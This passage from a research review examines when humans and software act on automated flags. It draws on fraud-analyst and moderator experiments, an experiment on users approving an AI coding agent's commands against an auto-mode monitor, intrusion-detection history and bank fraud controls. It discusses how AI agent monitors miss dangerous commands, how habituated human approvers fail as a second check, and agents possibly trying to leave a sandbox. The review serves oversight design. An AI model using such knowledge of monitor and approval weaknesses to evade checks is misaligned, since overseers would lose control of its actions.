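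*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. The new experiment used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, and measured how much revenue their mistakes cost. It also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Each of the seven conditions covered 500 payments.

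| What analysts saw | Average time | Escalated | Correct | Revenue lost to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79 seconds | 5.9% | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51 seconds | 2.2% | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 67 seconds | 3.2% | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 66 seconds | 2.8% | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58 seconds | 2.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| With random features | 56 seconds | 1.2% | 82.7% | 9.0% |
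| With irrelevant features | 62 seconds | 1.6% | 81.2% | 9.7% |

The score alone cut escalations by 63% and saved almost half a minute per payment. Genuine explanations slowed the analysts down again without improving any measure of their decisions. Analysts did about as well with sham explanations as with genuine ones, even though they rated the sham ones as much poorer information. Genuine explanations mostly made them feel better informed. The share of decisions they were sure about rose from 24% with the score to between 27% and 36% with explanations.

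The score mainly helped the analysts work faster. Lost revenue fell from 9.5% to 8.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Both experiments had only three participants, who saw the explanations last, after much practice.

The two experiments had conflicting results on whether a score makes analysts less accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the artificial fraud rate in the earlier one explains the conflict. Analysts who expect most payments to be honest will approve most of them, which leads to many errors when half the sample is fraud. If they are right, tests of human reviewers, like tests of monitors, can mislead when the share of harmful cases is far from what people see at work.

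Later evidence on professionals is thin. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), there have been few tests of how trust signals change security analysts' decisions. The clearest result in favour of explanations comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), a study of 25 professional moderators at the social network Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, a third with no explanation, a third with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with the offending words highlighted and labelled, for example as "dehumanising comparison".

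Showing the rule didn't affect the moderators' speed, and 12% of them said they ignored it completely. The highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, and 84% of the moderators preferred them. Accuracy didn't change in either case, even on the posts where Calabrese and colleagues had deliberately attached a wrong explanation. A highlight with a label is close to the minimal reason described earlier, a pointer with a category code, and a moderator can check it quickly. However, the highlights came from human annotations because the best available model was too unreliable to produce them, and a monitor that often highlighted the wrong words might save no time.

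### Approving an agent's commands

Reviewers in these experiments knew their job was to look for fraud, phishing or abuse. People who use a coding agent are trying to get software written, and the agent keeps asking them for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well these users protect themselves.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the monitor in auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

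The monitor let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the monitor's, they would have refused about 16. A person asked to approve commands the monitor has already passed is therefore a poor second check, at least when prompts look like these.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like habituation, in which people stop reacting to something they see repeatedly. But the testers who got that far may have been the quicker and less careful ones, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

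*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers similar evidence from 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, they approved more of this code and commented on it less, while approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The study calls this only suggestive evidence of habituation, because the reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good.

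The comparison between people and the monitor is not quite fair. Anthropic, which sells the product, doesn't report how often either one raised false alarms in this experiment, and a monitor that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the harmful ones. Auto mode is more selective than that, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the staff sessions described earlier. The testers also had no stake in the code, so they might have been less careful than they would be with their own production database.

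More importantly for flags, the prompts contained no warning. They asked for permission in the usual way, and in normal use people approve 97% of such requests. The experiment shows that routine approval is a weak safeguard against a rare dangerous command, but not that people would approve a command that a monitor had flagged. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Plans may deserve rejection more often than commands do, but the figure suggests that people can still reject requests when they are fewer and easier to understand.

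Many permission prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people can see a permission request without understanding it, and that they pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated.

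In the worked example, pausing an agent on an unexplained flag stopped being worthwhile once users resumed 95% of the harmful sessions. That figure was a guess, but Anthropic's testers approved about the same share of dangerous commands after only 50 prompts.

A monitor can cause the same fatigue with its own flags. In the example, passing on only the flags with a checkable reason would cut the number people see per harmful trajectory from about 112 to eight. This reduction in false alarms may be the most useful thing a search for reasons does for human reviewers, and they can benefit from it even if they never read the reasons.

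### Whether reviewers agree

All of these experiments counted mistakes, which requires knowing the correct answer. Someone can usually establish whether an email was phishing or a transaction was fraudulent. But the correct answer for an AI agent's action is often just what a careful person would have flagged, and careful people may disagree.

Researchers usually measure agreement between two people with Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the fact that two people who flag very little will agree on most cases by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged at random at their own usual rate, then

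$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Complete agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. A negative value means that they agree less often than chance would produce.

In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three annotators to read the same 56 actions by a coding agent that struggled with a bug and eventually fixed it. The annotators worked separately, using the same written instructions, and marked where somebody should have made the agent pause, reconsider or say what was unclear. They flagged eight, six and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three.

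The two annotators who agreed most show why correcting for chance agreement matters. They flagged eight and six of the 56 actions, with three in common, so they agreed on 48, or 86%. If they had flagged the same numbers of actions at random, they would have agreed on 78% on average. Kappa is therefore (0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or 0.35, which is conventionally considered only fair agreement. The other two pairs scored 0.09 and −0.18.

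The study covered only one trajectory and three people, so the exact values mean little. With so few flags, random flagging would rarely put the same action on all three lists. The question was also when to help a stuck agent, which is more a matter of taste than whether an agent stole a password. Even so, the result casts some doubt on measuring a monitor's precision by asking one engineer which flags were right, since a different engineer might have produced a very different number.

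In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) separated the decision to intervene from the kind of problem. Three computer-science students read 156 short scenarios in which an agent was about to do something for a user. For each, they chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two people.

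Annotators' agreement on whether the agent should go ahead at all had an alpha of 0.54, compared with 0.44 across all four responses. When they agreed that the agent should not simply act, they often disagreed about why. They chose among only three categories of reason, and few of the scenarios involved anything except permission, but the 95% interval for agreement on the reason alone (0.007 to 0.415) was entirely below the interval for agreement on whether to intervene (0.44 to 0.64). An operator that requires reviewers to agree on the reason before it acts will therefore act less often than one that requires them to agree only that something is wrong.

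The students disagreed a good deal about what a user's request permits. In one pair of scenarios, an agent is about to move a meeting. The user asked for the move in one version, but in the other asked the agent only to look for conflicts and report back. Across 12 such pairs, 81% of votes were for letting the agent act when the user had asked for the action, and still 53% when the user had not. Most of the misses by auto mode's monitor involved the same kind of question, and perhaps people would have disagreed about some of those cases too.

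Agreement can be much higher. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied small language models that ask needless questions. For example, a user tells the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means even though there is only one. A simple program decided when a supervisor should step in by checking whether the request matched one item or several. Two people judged 60 of the episodes without seeing the program's verdicts. Their agreement with the program, measured by kappa, was 0.90 and 0.93, and their agreement with each other was 0.97.

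These figures are a little less reliable than they look. One annotator was the study's first author, who could have read the correct answers from the episode labels but reports not having noticed them. The other pressed the wrong key three times, and one of the agreement figures was 0.79 before Zavattari and colleagues corrected those entries. The task was also far easier than reading a real agent's log.

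### Reasons and written rules

The low and high figures come from different tasks, and none of these studies gave people the same cases with and without a rule, so the contrast doesn't prove that rules produce agreement. But it's plausible that they do. In the payments case, "credential access at action 212" gives the engineer a fact to check, but whether that fact is a fault depends on who may read the file. If the company has never decided that, two engineers can confirm the same fact and still disagree about the flag.

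People who ask for a reason therefore partly want a rule. The operator has to write that rule, because better explanations from the monitor can't supply it. Pochampally found that three language models applied explicit written policies with an average accuracy of 97% to 100% across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. On the scenarios without such rules, ten models agreed with the students' majority view only 51% to 73% of the time. The cases with written policies were simpler, which must explain some of the difference.

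Written instructions are not enough by themselves. Modgil's annotators had them too, but each annotator had to decide what counted as, for example, "narrow edits to a structural problem". The program in the study of needless questions only counted how many items matched the request, which anyone can do. Its few remaining disagreements with the annotators were about questions that offered the user an option that did not exist, a fault its rules did not cover.

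When reviewers have good rules, the reason given for a flag can be short. Snapchat's moderators knew their policy well, which would explain why quoting the rule didn't help them while pointing to the offending words saved time. A reviewer of AI agents who knows that no agent may open a production password file needs only the number of the action that opened it. Without such a rule, reviewers may still disagree after reading a full page of justification, because they are arguing about what the policy should be.

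Rules can also be stricter than users want. In *DelegationBench*, the models' willingness to take an action fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when nobody had asked for it, but in eight of the 12 cases a majority of the students would still have let the agent go ahead. If an operator banned unrequested actions, its monitor could cite the rule and the action for every flag, and many users would still think the flag was wrong.

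## Records from intrusion detection

Companies had intrusion detectors on their computer networks decades before they had AI agents, so security teams know from experience what happens when people ignore a true alarm or software acts on a false one.

### Known attacks and unusual activity

The usual starting point is *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), which gives US federal agencies the advice of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2007 version is still current. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but later retired the draft because the comments it had collected no longer fitted the technology. The guide's product descriptions are dated, but its main distinctions still hold.

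A signature is a pattern that matches a known threat, such as an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called freepics.exe. The detector compares each event with its list of patterns. If the attacker renames the file to freepics2.exe, the signature misses it. Signatures also miss attacks that unfold over several events if no single event looks bad.

An anomaly detector, the statistical outlier detector described earlier, usually needs days or weeks to build its profile of normal activity. It might learn that web traffic takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours and raise an alarm when the share is much higher. This can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it can also flag a large file transfer that maintenance staff make once a month, if they made none while the detector was learning. If an attacker is already active during that time, the attacker's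 activity becomes part of the profile. If the profile updates itself, an attacker can also shift it by increasing activity slowly enough.

A signature alarm usually shows what kind of threat the detector matched and on which machine. Some products also let analysts read the rule to help them work out why it fired. Scarfone and Mell warned in a NIST guide almost twenty years ago that analysts often struggle to tell why an anomaly alarm fired or whether it is right, because so many events may have contributed to it. Many anomaly alarms are therefore unexplained flags.

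### When the software may block

An intrusion detection system only raises alarms, while an intrusion prevention system can also act on them. It can end a connection, block an account or cut off the machine under attack. It can also respond more narrowly, for example by stripping an infected attachment from an email and delivering the rest. Administrators usually choose the response for each type of alarm, and they can turn off all blocking.

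Scarfone and Mell advise starting with a few sensors and with blocking turned off, because a new system raises many false alarms until it is tuned. Some products have a simulation mode, which records what the system would have blocked without blocking it, so administrators can correct the settings before any legitimate traffic is at risk. Scarfone and Mell also report that most organisations using systems that look for unusual traffic flows blocked traffic sparingly or not at all, because a single mistaken block could cause major disruption. When these organisations did use blocking, they mostly used it against a specific known threat, such as a new worm.

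This resembles the position that stronger interventions need fuller reasons, but the guide's argument is about false alarms, not missing explanations. In practice the two are hard to separate. A signature fires for the same thing every time, so a team soon learns how often it is right. An anomaly detector may fire for a different cause each time, so its past accuracy is less useful for judging the next alarm. Administrators who trust signatures more may be relying on the stated reason, the track record or both. Blocking on anomaly alarms was also less useful because many of these systems received traffic data in batches, every one to 30 minutes, and a fast attack could be over before the alarm.

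Most organisations are still cautious about automatic responses. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), a security training institute's survey of about 300 respondents, found that 13% had fully integrated automated responses, 66% had done so partially and 15% not at all. The share with full automation was 16% a year earlier. Lemon thinks the drop probably reflects worries about false positives and disruption to the business, but three points could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Of the organisations that automate the step from alarm to response, 76% use playbooks. These are procedures written in advance for a given type of alarm, so they are hard to apply to an alarm of no recognisable type.

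Security staff seem to be at least as careful with language models. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts written on Reddit security forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Practitioners mostly described using language models to support their own decisions. Fewer used them to sort alarms under human supervision, and very few let them contain a threat unaided. Nobody can verify who wrote these posts, and people who discuss new tools on Reddit are probably keener on them than their colleagues are.

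### The gap between unusual and hostile

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few networks relied on anomaly detection when researchers had published so much on it. They argued that intrusion detection differs from spam filtering and product recommendation, where machine learning had already succeeded. Machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, but an anomaly detector is supposed to find attacks unlike anything it has seen. Errors are also far more serious than a bad product recommendation, and network traffic varies so much that "normal" is difficult to define.

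Sommer and Paxson's best-known point is that anomaly detectors leave a semantic gap, because a profile of normal activity can show that something is unusual but not that it is an attack. Part of the missing information is the organisation's policy, since a file-sharing program may be acceptable at a university and forbidden at a bank. Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrow task and finding out which features it relies on and why those features should indicate an attack. A detector that scores well for reasons nobody understands may be relying on a quirk of the test data.

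Their point about adoption is out of date. In Lemon's survey, 53% of respondents used machine learning to detect threats. The share who called it very or extremely useful rose from 36% in 2024 to 49% in 2025. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* reports that 79% of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alarms, used AI tools of some kind, although only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. SANS drew that survey's main results from 444 respondents.

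The semantic gap has been more persistent. Only 16% of Lemon's respondents rated AI and machine-learning tools extremely effective at identifying threats, compared with 43% for software that watches individual computers. Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, found that AI and machine learning ranked at the bottom for satisfaction. This may be partly because 42% of the centres ran these tools without adjusting them to their own network. A language model can now try to bridge the gap by searching the logs around an anomaly and describing what the anomaly seems to mean. AIDA, the alert-sorting system described earlier, did this well in its tests. But the model must still be given the organisation's policy, and somebody must still check that its account is true.

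### What analysts want from an alarm

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. The title comes from a lead analyst who put the share of false alarms at 99% and added that "we still have to look at them".

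Most of those alarms were what analysts called benign triggers, in which the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. Analysts distinguished these from false alarms, in which nothing relevant happened. One rule reports outdated versions of Java and is always correct, but many companies have decided to keep running old versions. Another rule looks for "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database. It fired whenever one customer, a furniture seller, took an order for a drop table. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off because it also covered real attacks.

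Benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches harmless activity, make precision ambiguous. Suppose that out of 100 alarms, one is an attack, nine are detector errors and 90 are benign triggers. Precision is 1% if only attacks count as correct, and 91% if every alarm where the rule matched what it was meant to match counts. An engineer who sees the 1% figure may try to fix a detector that works, when the remedy is a list of exceptions or a different policy.

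A benign trigger can also come with a clear explanation. "Outdated Java on this server" identifies the problem and its location, and anyone can check it, but the company still has no use for the alarm. Coding agents probably produce many benign triggers. Their ordinary work includes listing files, running shell commands, installing packages and reading configuration files that contain passwords, and an intruder exploring a machine does much the same.

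Several interviewees complained that commercial detectors were black boxes whose logic was secret and whose alarms came with only a one-sentence description. One incident responder could not have "really high respect" for a tool that gave no reason for its alarms. Another said that nobody acts on an unclear alarm because the analyst can't confirm that anything bad has happened. Interviewees most trusted alarms from rules that the centre's own staff had written to combine several sources. Those rules are easier to understand, but they are also better adapted to the network and based on more evidence, so the interviews can't show that explanation was the reason for the trust.

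Much of the information analysts needed was outside the detector. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before discovering that the customer had just bought that company. Another team overlooked a customer's different working week and was alarmed when the network went quiet on a Friday. In both cases, an account of what moved the detector's score would have repeated what the analysts already knew. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend that alarms be reliable, explainable, analytical (supporting the analyst's own questions), contextual and transferable (adaptable to a new network).

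Interviews are good evidence of what annoys analysts, but not of what would improve their decisions. People can want something that doesn't help them, like the fraud analysts who felt more confident with explanations but didn't make better decisions. The researchers also interviewed only a small sample, which they recruited through their own contacts.

### Right verdicts without good reasons

Analysts have trouble giving reasons themselves. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each indicated a true security problem and why. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but rarely gave a correct justification.

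The significance of the 83% figure depends on the mix of alarms, since if most are false, someone who dismisses every alarm will usually be right. Twelve people at one centre are also weak evidence for a general claim. Still, the result suggests that experienced staff often judge an alarm much as a trained classifier does, by its resemblance to past alarms, and can't fully explain how. If so, a rule that no one may act without a correct reason would block action on many correct verdicts from humans as well as from the monitor. But without a good reason, a colleague can't check a verdict and a newcomer can't learn from it. Moosmann and colleagues reviewed 257 research documents and found that the question had received little attention.

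### Alarms that nobody investigates

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper published by SANS, reports that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. It also cites SANS's 2025 survey, which found that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace. Companies that sell security tools have published both higher and lower figures. A Vectra AI survey of 1,450 professionals put the share of unaddressed alerts at 63%, according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. A Prophet Security survey put it at just under a third, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*.

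The three figures range from a third to almost two-thirds, which is too wide a spread for them to measure the same thing. Respondents estimated the shares themselves, and some may count an alert that a rule closes automatically as investigated while others do not. The sellers also benefit if the problem looks large. Still, all three figures support the claim that leaving a sizeable share of alarms unread is common.

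Whether skipping alarms is bad practice depends on which ones people skip. A team that ranks its alarms well and reads only the top half may be making good use of its time, but it needs to review a random sample of the rest to find out.

### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers and up to 70 million customer records from Target, a large US retailer. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee, reconstructs the attack from press coverage and expert analyses. Target had not yet finished its own investigation, so some details may be wrong.

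The attackers apparently got into Target's network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put one program on the shops' payment terminals to copy card data, and another on a server inside the network to send the data out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network |
| Around 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
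| 30 November | Attackers install the program that sends data out; FireEye, a malware detector, raises urgent alerts about the same server |
| 2–3 December | Attackers install two updates, which set off more FireEye alerts; data starts to leave |
| 12 December | The Department of Justice tells Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Target removes most of the malware |

Target had installed FireEye only months before, for $1.6 million. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's security centre in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to the centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. FireEye could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off.

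Nobody has publicly established why staff in Minneapolis did nothing. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which means little more than "harmful program". The Senate staff suggest that employees might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often, which is a plausible guess. Staff at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, dismissed almost 60,000 alarms during a breach because they thought the alarms were false, according to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on DataBreaches.net.

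The analysts had more information than the alert's name, although the case is often told as a story about an unhelpful alert. They knew which server was affected. A second product from a different company had detected malicious behaviour on the same server two days earlier, and FireEye had reportedly also identified the addresses where the stolen data would be sent. Anyone who opened the case could have found a specific, checkable reason for the alert within hours, and the data did not begin to leave until 2 December. A more informative name might have persuaded somebody to look, but a rule requiring a second check of every urgent alert, explained or not, would have been enough to start the search.

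There was a practical reason to turn off automatic deletion. Experts quoted in the same post said the vast majority of FireEye's customers did so, because the product was known to mistake legitimate data for malware and could halt email and web traffic. An interviewee from a public body in Alahmadi's study said security teams are there "to maintain availability above all else". A security team gets complaints the same day if it blocks legitimate traffic, but the damage from a missed attack may come months later and fall on customers.

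Under the expected-cost rule, if wrongly deleting a file does a hundredth as much harm as the theft that deletion would prevent, deletion is worthwhile whenever more than about 1% of the alarms are right. The lead analyst's complaint implies a precision of 1%, which makes the decision roughly a toss-up. An alarm should be much more likely to be right when two products agree, so Target could have reserved automatic action for servers that both had flagged. Deletion might not have ended the attack, since the intruders were already inside and replaced their program twice in three days. The Senate staff also mention letting the company's servers send files only to approved addresses, a precaution that needs no alarm.

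### When a false alarm acts by itself

The opposite failure had happened three years earlier. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers an update with a faulty signature. The update caused McAfee's software to misidentify svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. On many computers running Windows XP, the software automatically removed or quarantined the file. Computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly, and some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed non-urgent operations.

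This alarm came with a reason that named the virus and the file. That was more specific than "malware.binary", and a technician who knew Windows could have recognised the error quickly. But the software acted before anyone read the reason, so the reason protected nobody. Requiring a monitor to state its reason does little good unless a person or an independent check tests that reason before the monitor intervenes.

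The mistakes also came all at once. An estimate that treated false alarms as separate events, each doing little harm, would have been far too low, because every machine with the same software and version of Windows was exposed on the same morning. A company that runs thousands of agents under one monitor is exposed in the same way, since one bad update to the monitor could stop all of them within minutes.

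An attacker may be able to cause such a failure deliberately. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a May 2026 SANS paper by Enriquez, examines how someone could manipulate an AI-driven response system into disrupting the business it protects, and calls for limits on what the system may do to privileged accounts and machines. The simulation mode in the NIST guide is an easy defence against accidental errors like McAfee's. An operator can run each new version of a monitor on the previous day's sessions, count how many it would have stopped, and let it stop agents only after somebody has reviewed those cases.

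## Records from fraud control

Card issuers, banks and benefit agencies all act on automated flags, but they differ in how much they will do based on a flag alone. A card issuer may refuse a purchase because of a score alone. At a US bank, somebody has to write down what looks suspicious before the bank reports a customer for suspected money laundering. Michigan's unemployment agency went furthest, letting software turn flags into findings of fraud, with large penalties, for almost two years.

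### Card payments

When a customer pays by card, the shop's request goes to the bank that issued the card, which has a second or two to reply. A model scores the payment on details such as the amount, the shop, the device and the customer's recent spending. Like the retailer in the fraud-analyst experiments, the bank approves payments with the lowest scores and refuses those with the highest. For scores in between, it may ask for an extra identity check, such as a one-time passcode or a confirmation in its app. Nobody can review a payment that quickly, so people review payments when there is more time, for example when an online shop holds an order before sending the goods.

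The model may attach reason codes to its score, such as "new device" or "unusual amount for this customer". These name the features that raised the score most, but they don't establish that a thief has the card. The bank also sends the shop a response code. Some response codes are specific, such as "expired card", but the bank often reports a suspected fraud as a general refusal, which leaves the customer at the till with an unexplained flag. Banks do this partly so that thieves testing stolen cards learn little from the response.

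By value, UK screening stops more theft than it misses. The industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat*, and lost £703.4 million to it, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. These figures imply that banks and card companies stopped about 70% of the money thieves tried to take. They cover online banking as well as cards, and they don't show how many genuine purchases banks refused. Banks could raise this share by refusing more payments. Some of the £1.68 billion might be genuine spending, because a customer whose purchase fails may pay with another card and never contact the bank.

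A score alone can justify a refusal mainly because mistakes are small and easy to correct. Thieves who used stolen card details to buy things remotely took £423.5 million in 2025 over 3.2 million cases, or about £132 per case. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so one case can include several purchases. Suppose a genuine customer can clear a mistaken refusal in the bank's app within a minute, and that the nuisance is equivalent to losing 50p. By the expected-cost rule, a refusal is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about 0.4%. If the customer can't clear it and the mistake costs £20, the chance has to be above 13%. The same score could justify a refusal at a bank with a good app but not at one with a two-hour telephone queue.

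The customer can also usually confirm whether a flag was right by answering a question like "Did you just try to spend £132 at this shop?", and nobody has to explain the score. Cardholders report many of the frauds that the model missed. A card issuer therefore learns about both false alarms and missed frauds, and can judge the model by its record. Operators of AI agents rarely get such quick answers. A user can say whether they wanted a file deleted, but probably not whether an odd command was part of an attempt to leave the sandbox.

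Identity checks get weaker as thieves learn to pass them. Which?, the UK consumer group, reports that the checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly, and Verafin describes criminals tricking people into revealing their one-time passcodes. Cases of remote purchase fraud rose 13% in 2025. Some false refusals are also serious. The 50p estimate is far too low for a traveller whose only card is refused late at night and who may have nowhere to sleep.

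In the UK, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require a provider that refuses a payment order to notify the customer and, "if possible", give its reasons, so some refusals can come without an explanation. If the reasons concern facts, the provider must also explain how to correct any factual errors that led to the refusal.

### Delaying a bank transfer

Asking the customer works much less well in authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. The victim ordered the payment and will say so. FStech reports that UK losses to this kind of fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million.

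Since October 2024, a UK bank that suspects such a fraud has been able to hold the payment while it makes enquiries. Normally the money has to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, as amended, let the bank wait until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. By the end of the next business day, the bank must establish those grounds and tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything they need to do, unless telling them would be unlawful.

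The UK financial regulator's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (FCA, 2024) explains what counts as reasonable grounds for suspicion. An unusual payment is only a basis for further enquiry, because even customers with steady habits sometimes do unusual things. Suspicion needs an "objective factual foundation", which is more than speculation but less than knowledge. Banks should consider their fraud-detection software's results together with the circumstances of the payment and their own intelligence.

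The guidance doesn't settle whether a high score could be enough by itself. A score that has usually been right is arguably an objective fact. But the notice should give the payer enough information to understand the risk, including the grounds for suspicion, and "our model scored your payment 0.91" would not do that.

A reason is also more useful here than in a card refusal, because the bank may need to change the victim's mind. Respondents to the FCA's consultation pointed out that a victim who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another bank if the first one refuses. A bank is more likely to prevent that if it can say "four other customers have reported this account" than if it can say only that the payment looked risky.

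The FCA originally planned to list risk factors and types of fraud. Most respondents who commented on the list wanted it changed or removed because they worried that it would soon be out of date and that firms would feel pressure to delay any payment that matched an item. Others supported the list because they feared delays to legitimate payments. The FCA replaced it with general principles, which leave more to banks' judgment but make it harder to predict which payments they will hold.

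A bank that delays a payment has to pay any interest and charges the delay directly causes, such as a late-payment fee, even if it never executes the payment. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment. It must release the payment as soon as its enquiries show that it should. The FCA also expects banks to record the grounds for suspicion, the length of each delay and whether the payment went through. A bank could use those records to work out how often each kind of suspicion was correct. When a member of parliament asked how often banks had used the power to delay payments in 2025, a Treasury minister replied that providers decide case by case whether to use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Payments* (2026).

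The duty to explain is stricter for a delay than for a refusal. This makes some sense, because a customer whose payment is refused can try to pay another way at once, while the FCA expects delayed money to stay in the payer's account, where the payer can't spend it. If the suspicion is still unresolved after four business days, the bank has to execute the payment or refuse it under the ordinary rules. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for research systems, by contrast, an unresolved flag leads to a pause.

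### Reporting money laundering

Banks also use software to look for signs of money laundering. One sign is structuring, in which someone splits cash into deposits just below $10,000, the level above which US banks must report cash transactions. When the software detects a suspicious pattern, it raises an alert. An analyst closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who looks at the customer's history, business and other accounts. If the bank decides the activity is suspicious, it files a suspicious activity report, which includes a narrative of who did what and why it looks suspicious.

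An alert alone doesn't oblige the bank to file a report. US regulators clarified this in October 2025 guidance, which Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) summarises. A bank need not report transactions at or near $10,000 unless it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect unlawful activity. A restaurant that deposits $9,600 every Monday may take about that much each weekend, and the investigator has to find out whether it does.

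Investigators have time to write these narratives. The usual deadline is 30 days after the bank detects facts that could justify a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. The report goes to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, and doesn't itself take money from anyone. But investigators write the narrative for law enforcement, and US law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, so an innocent customer can't use it to correct a mistake, as they could with the notice of a delayed payment.

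*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes rule-based monitoring as producing many alerts that analysts must review but that rarely lead to a case or a report. The share of alerts that become reports would be a poor measure of precision because it reflects how often the bank's own investigators agreed with the software. A bank that fears a fine for missing something may also report doubtful cases. The share of reports that helped an investigation would be a better measure, but banks often hear nothing after they file.

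The October 2025 guidance also covers the alerts that banks close. The NCUA (2025), the regulator of US credit unions, states that institutions have no duty to document a decision not to file. FinCEN had previously encouraged them to do so. Institutions that still document these decisions need to write only what their own procedures require, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*. Banks had complained that examiners expected more and more paperwork for these decisions.

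A US bank has to explain its decision when it reports suspicious activity, but not when it closes an alert without a report. Most alerts are closed this way, so the rule saves most of the writing. But if an analyst wrongly closes one type of alert for months, a later reviewer may find only a list of closed cases with no reasons. A bank could reduce that risk with little extra work by asking analysts to explain a random sample of closures.

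### AI triage that has to cite evidence

Language models can draft these explanations quickly, but they invent facts. Torres and colleagues built a system meant to prevent this. For each alert, it collects a small set of evidence, including the alert's trigger, the transactions around it, the customer's profile, the bank's policies and similar past cases, and gives each item an identifier. A language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and cites the items that support each claim. It also has to list contrary evidence and missing evidence.

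A separate program checks that every cited item exists and that amounts and dates match the evidence. If any check fails, the model gets a description of the error and tries again. The system then tests whether the stated reasons affect the recommendation. For example, it removes a key transaction from the bundle and reruns the model. If the model still cites that transaction, or doesn't adjust its recommendation in the expected direction, the explanation probably didn't reflect the basis for the recommendation.

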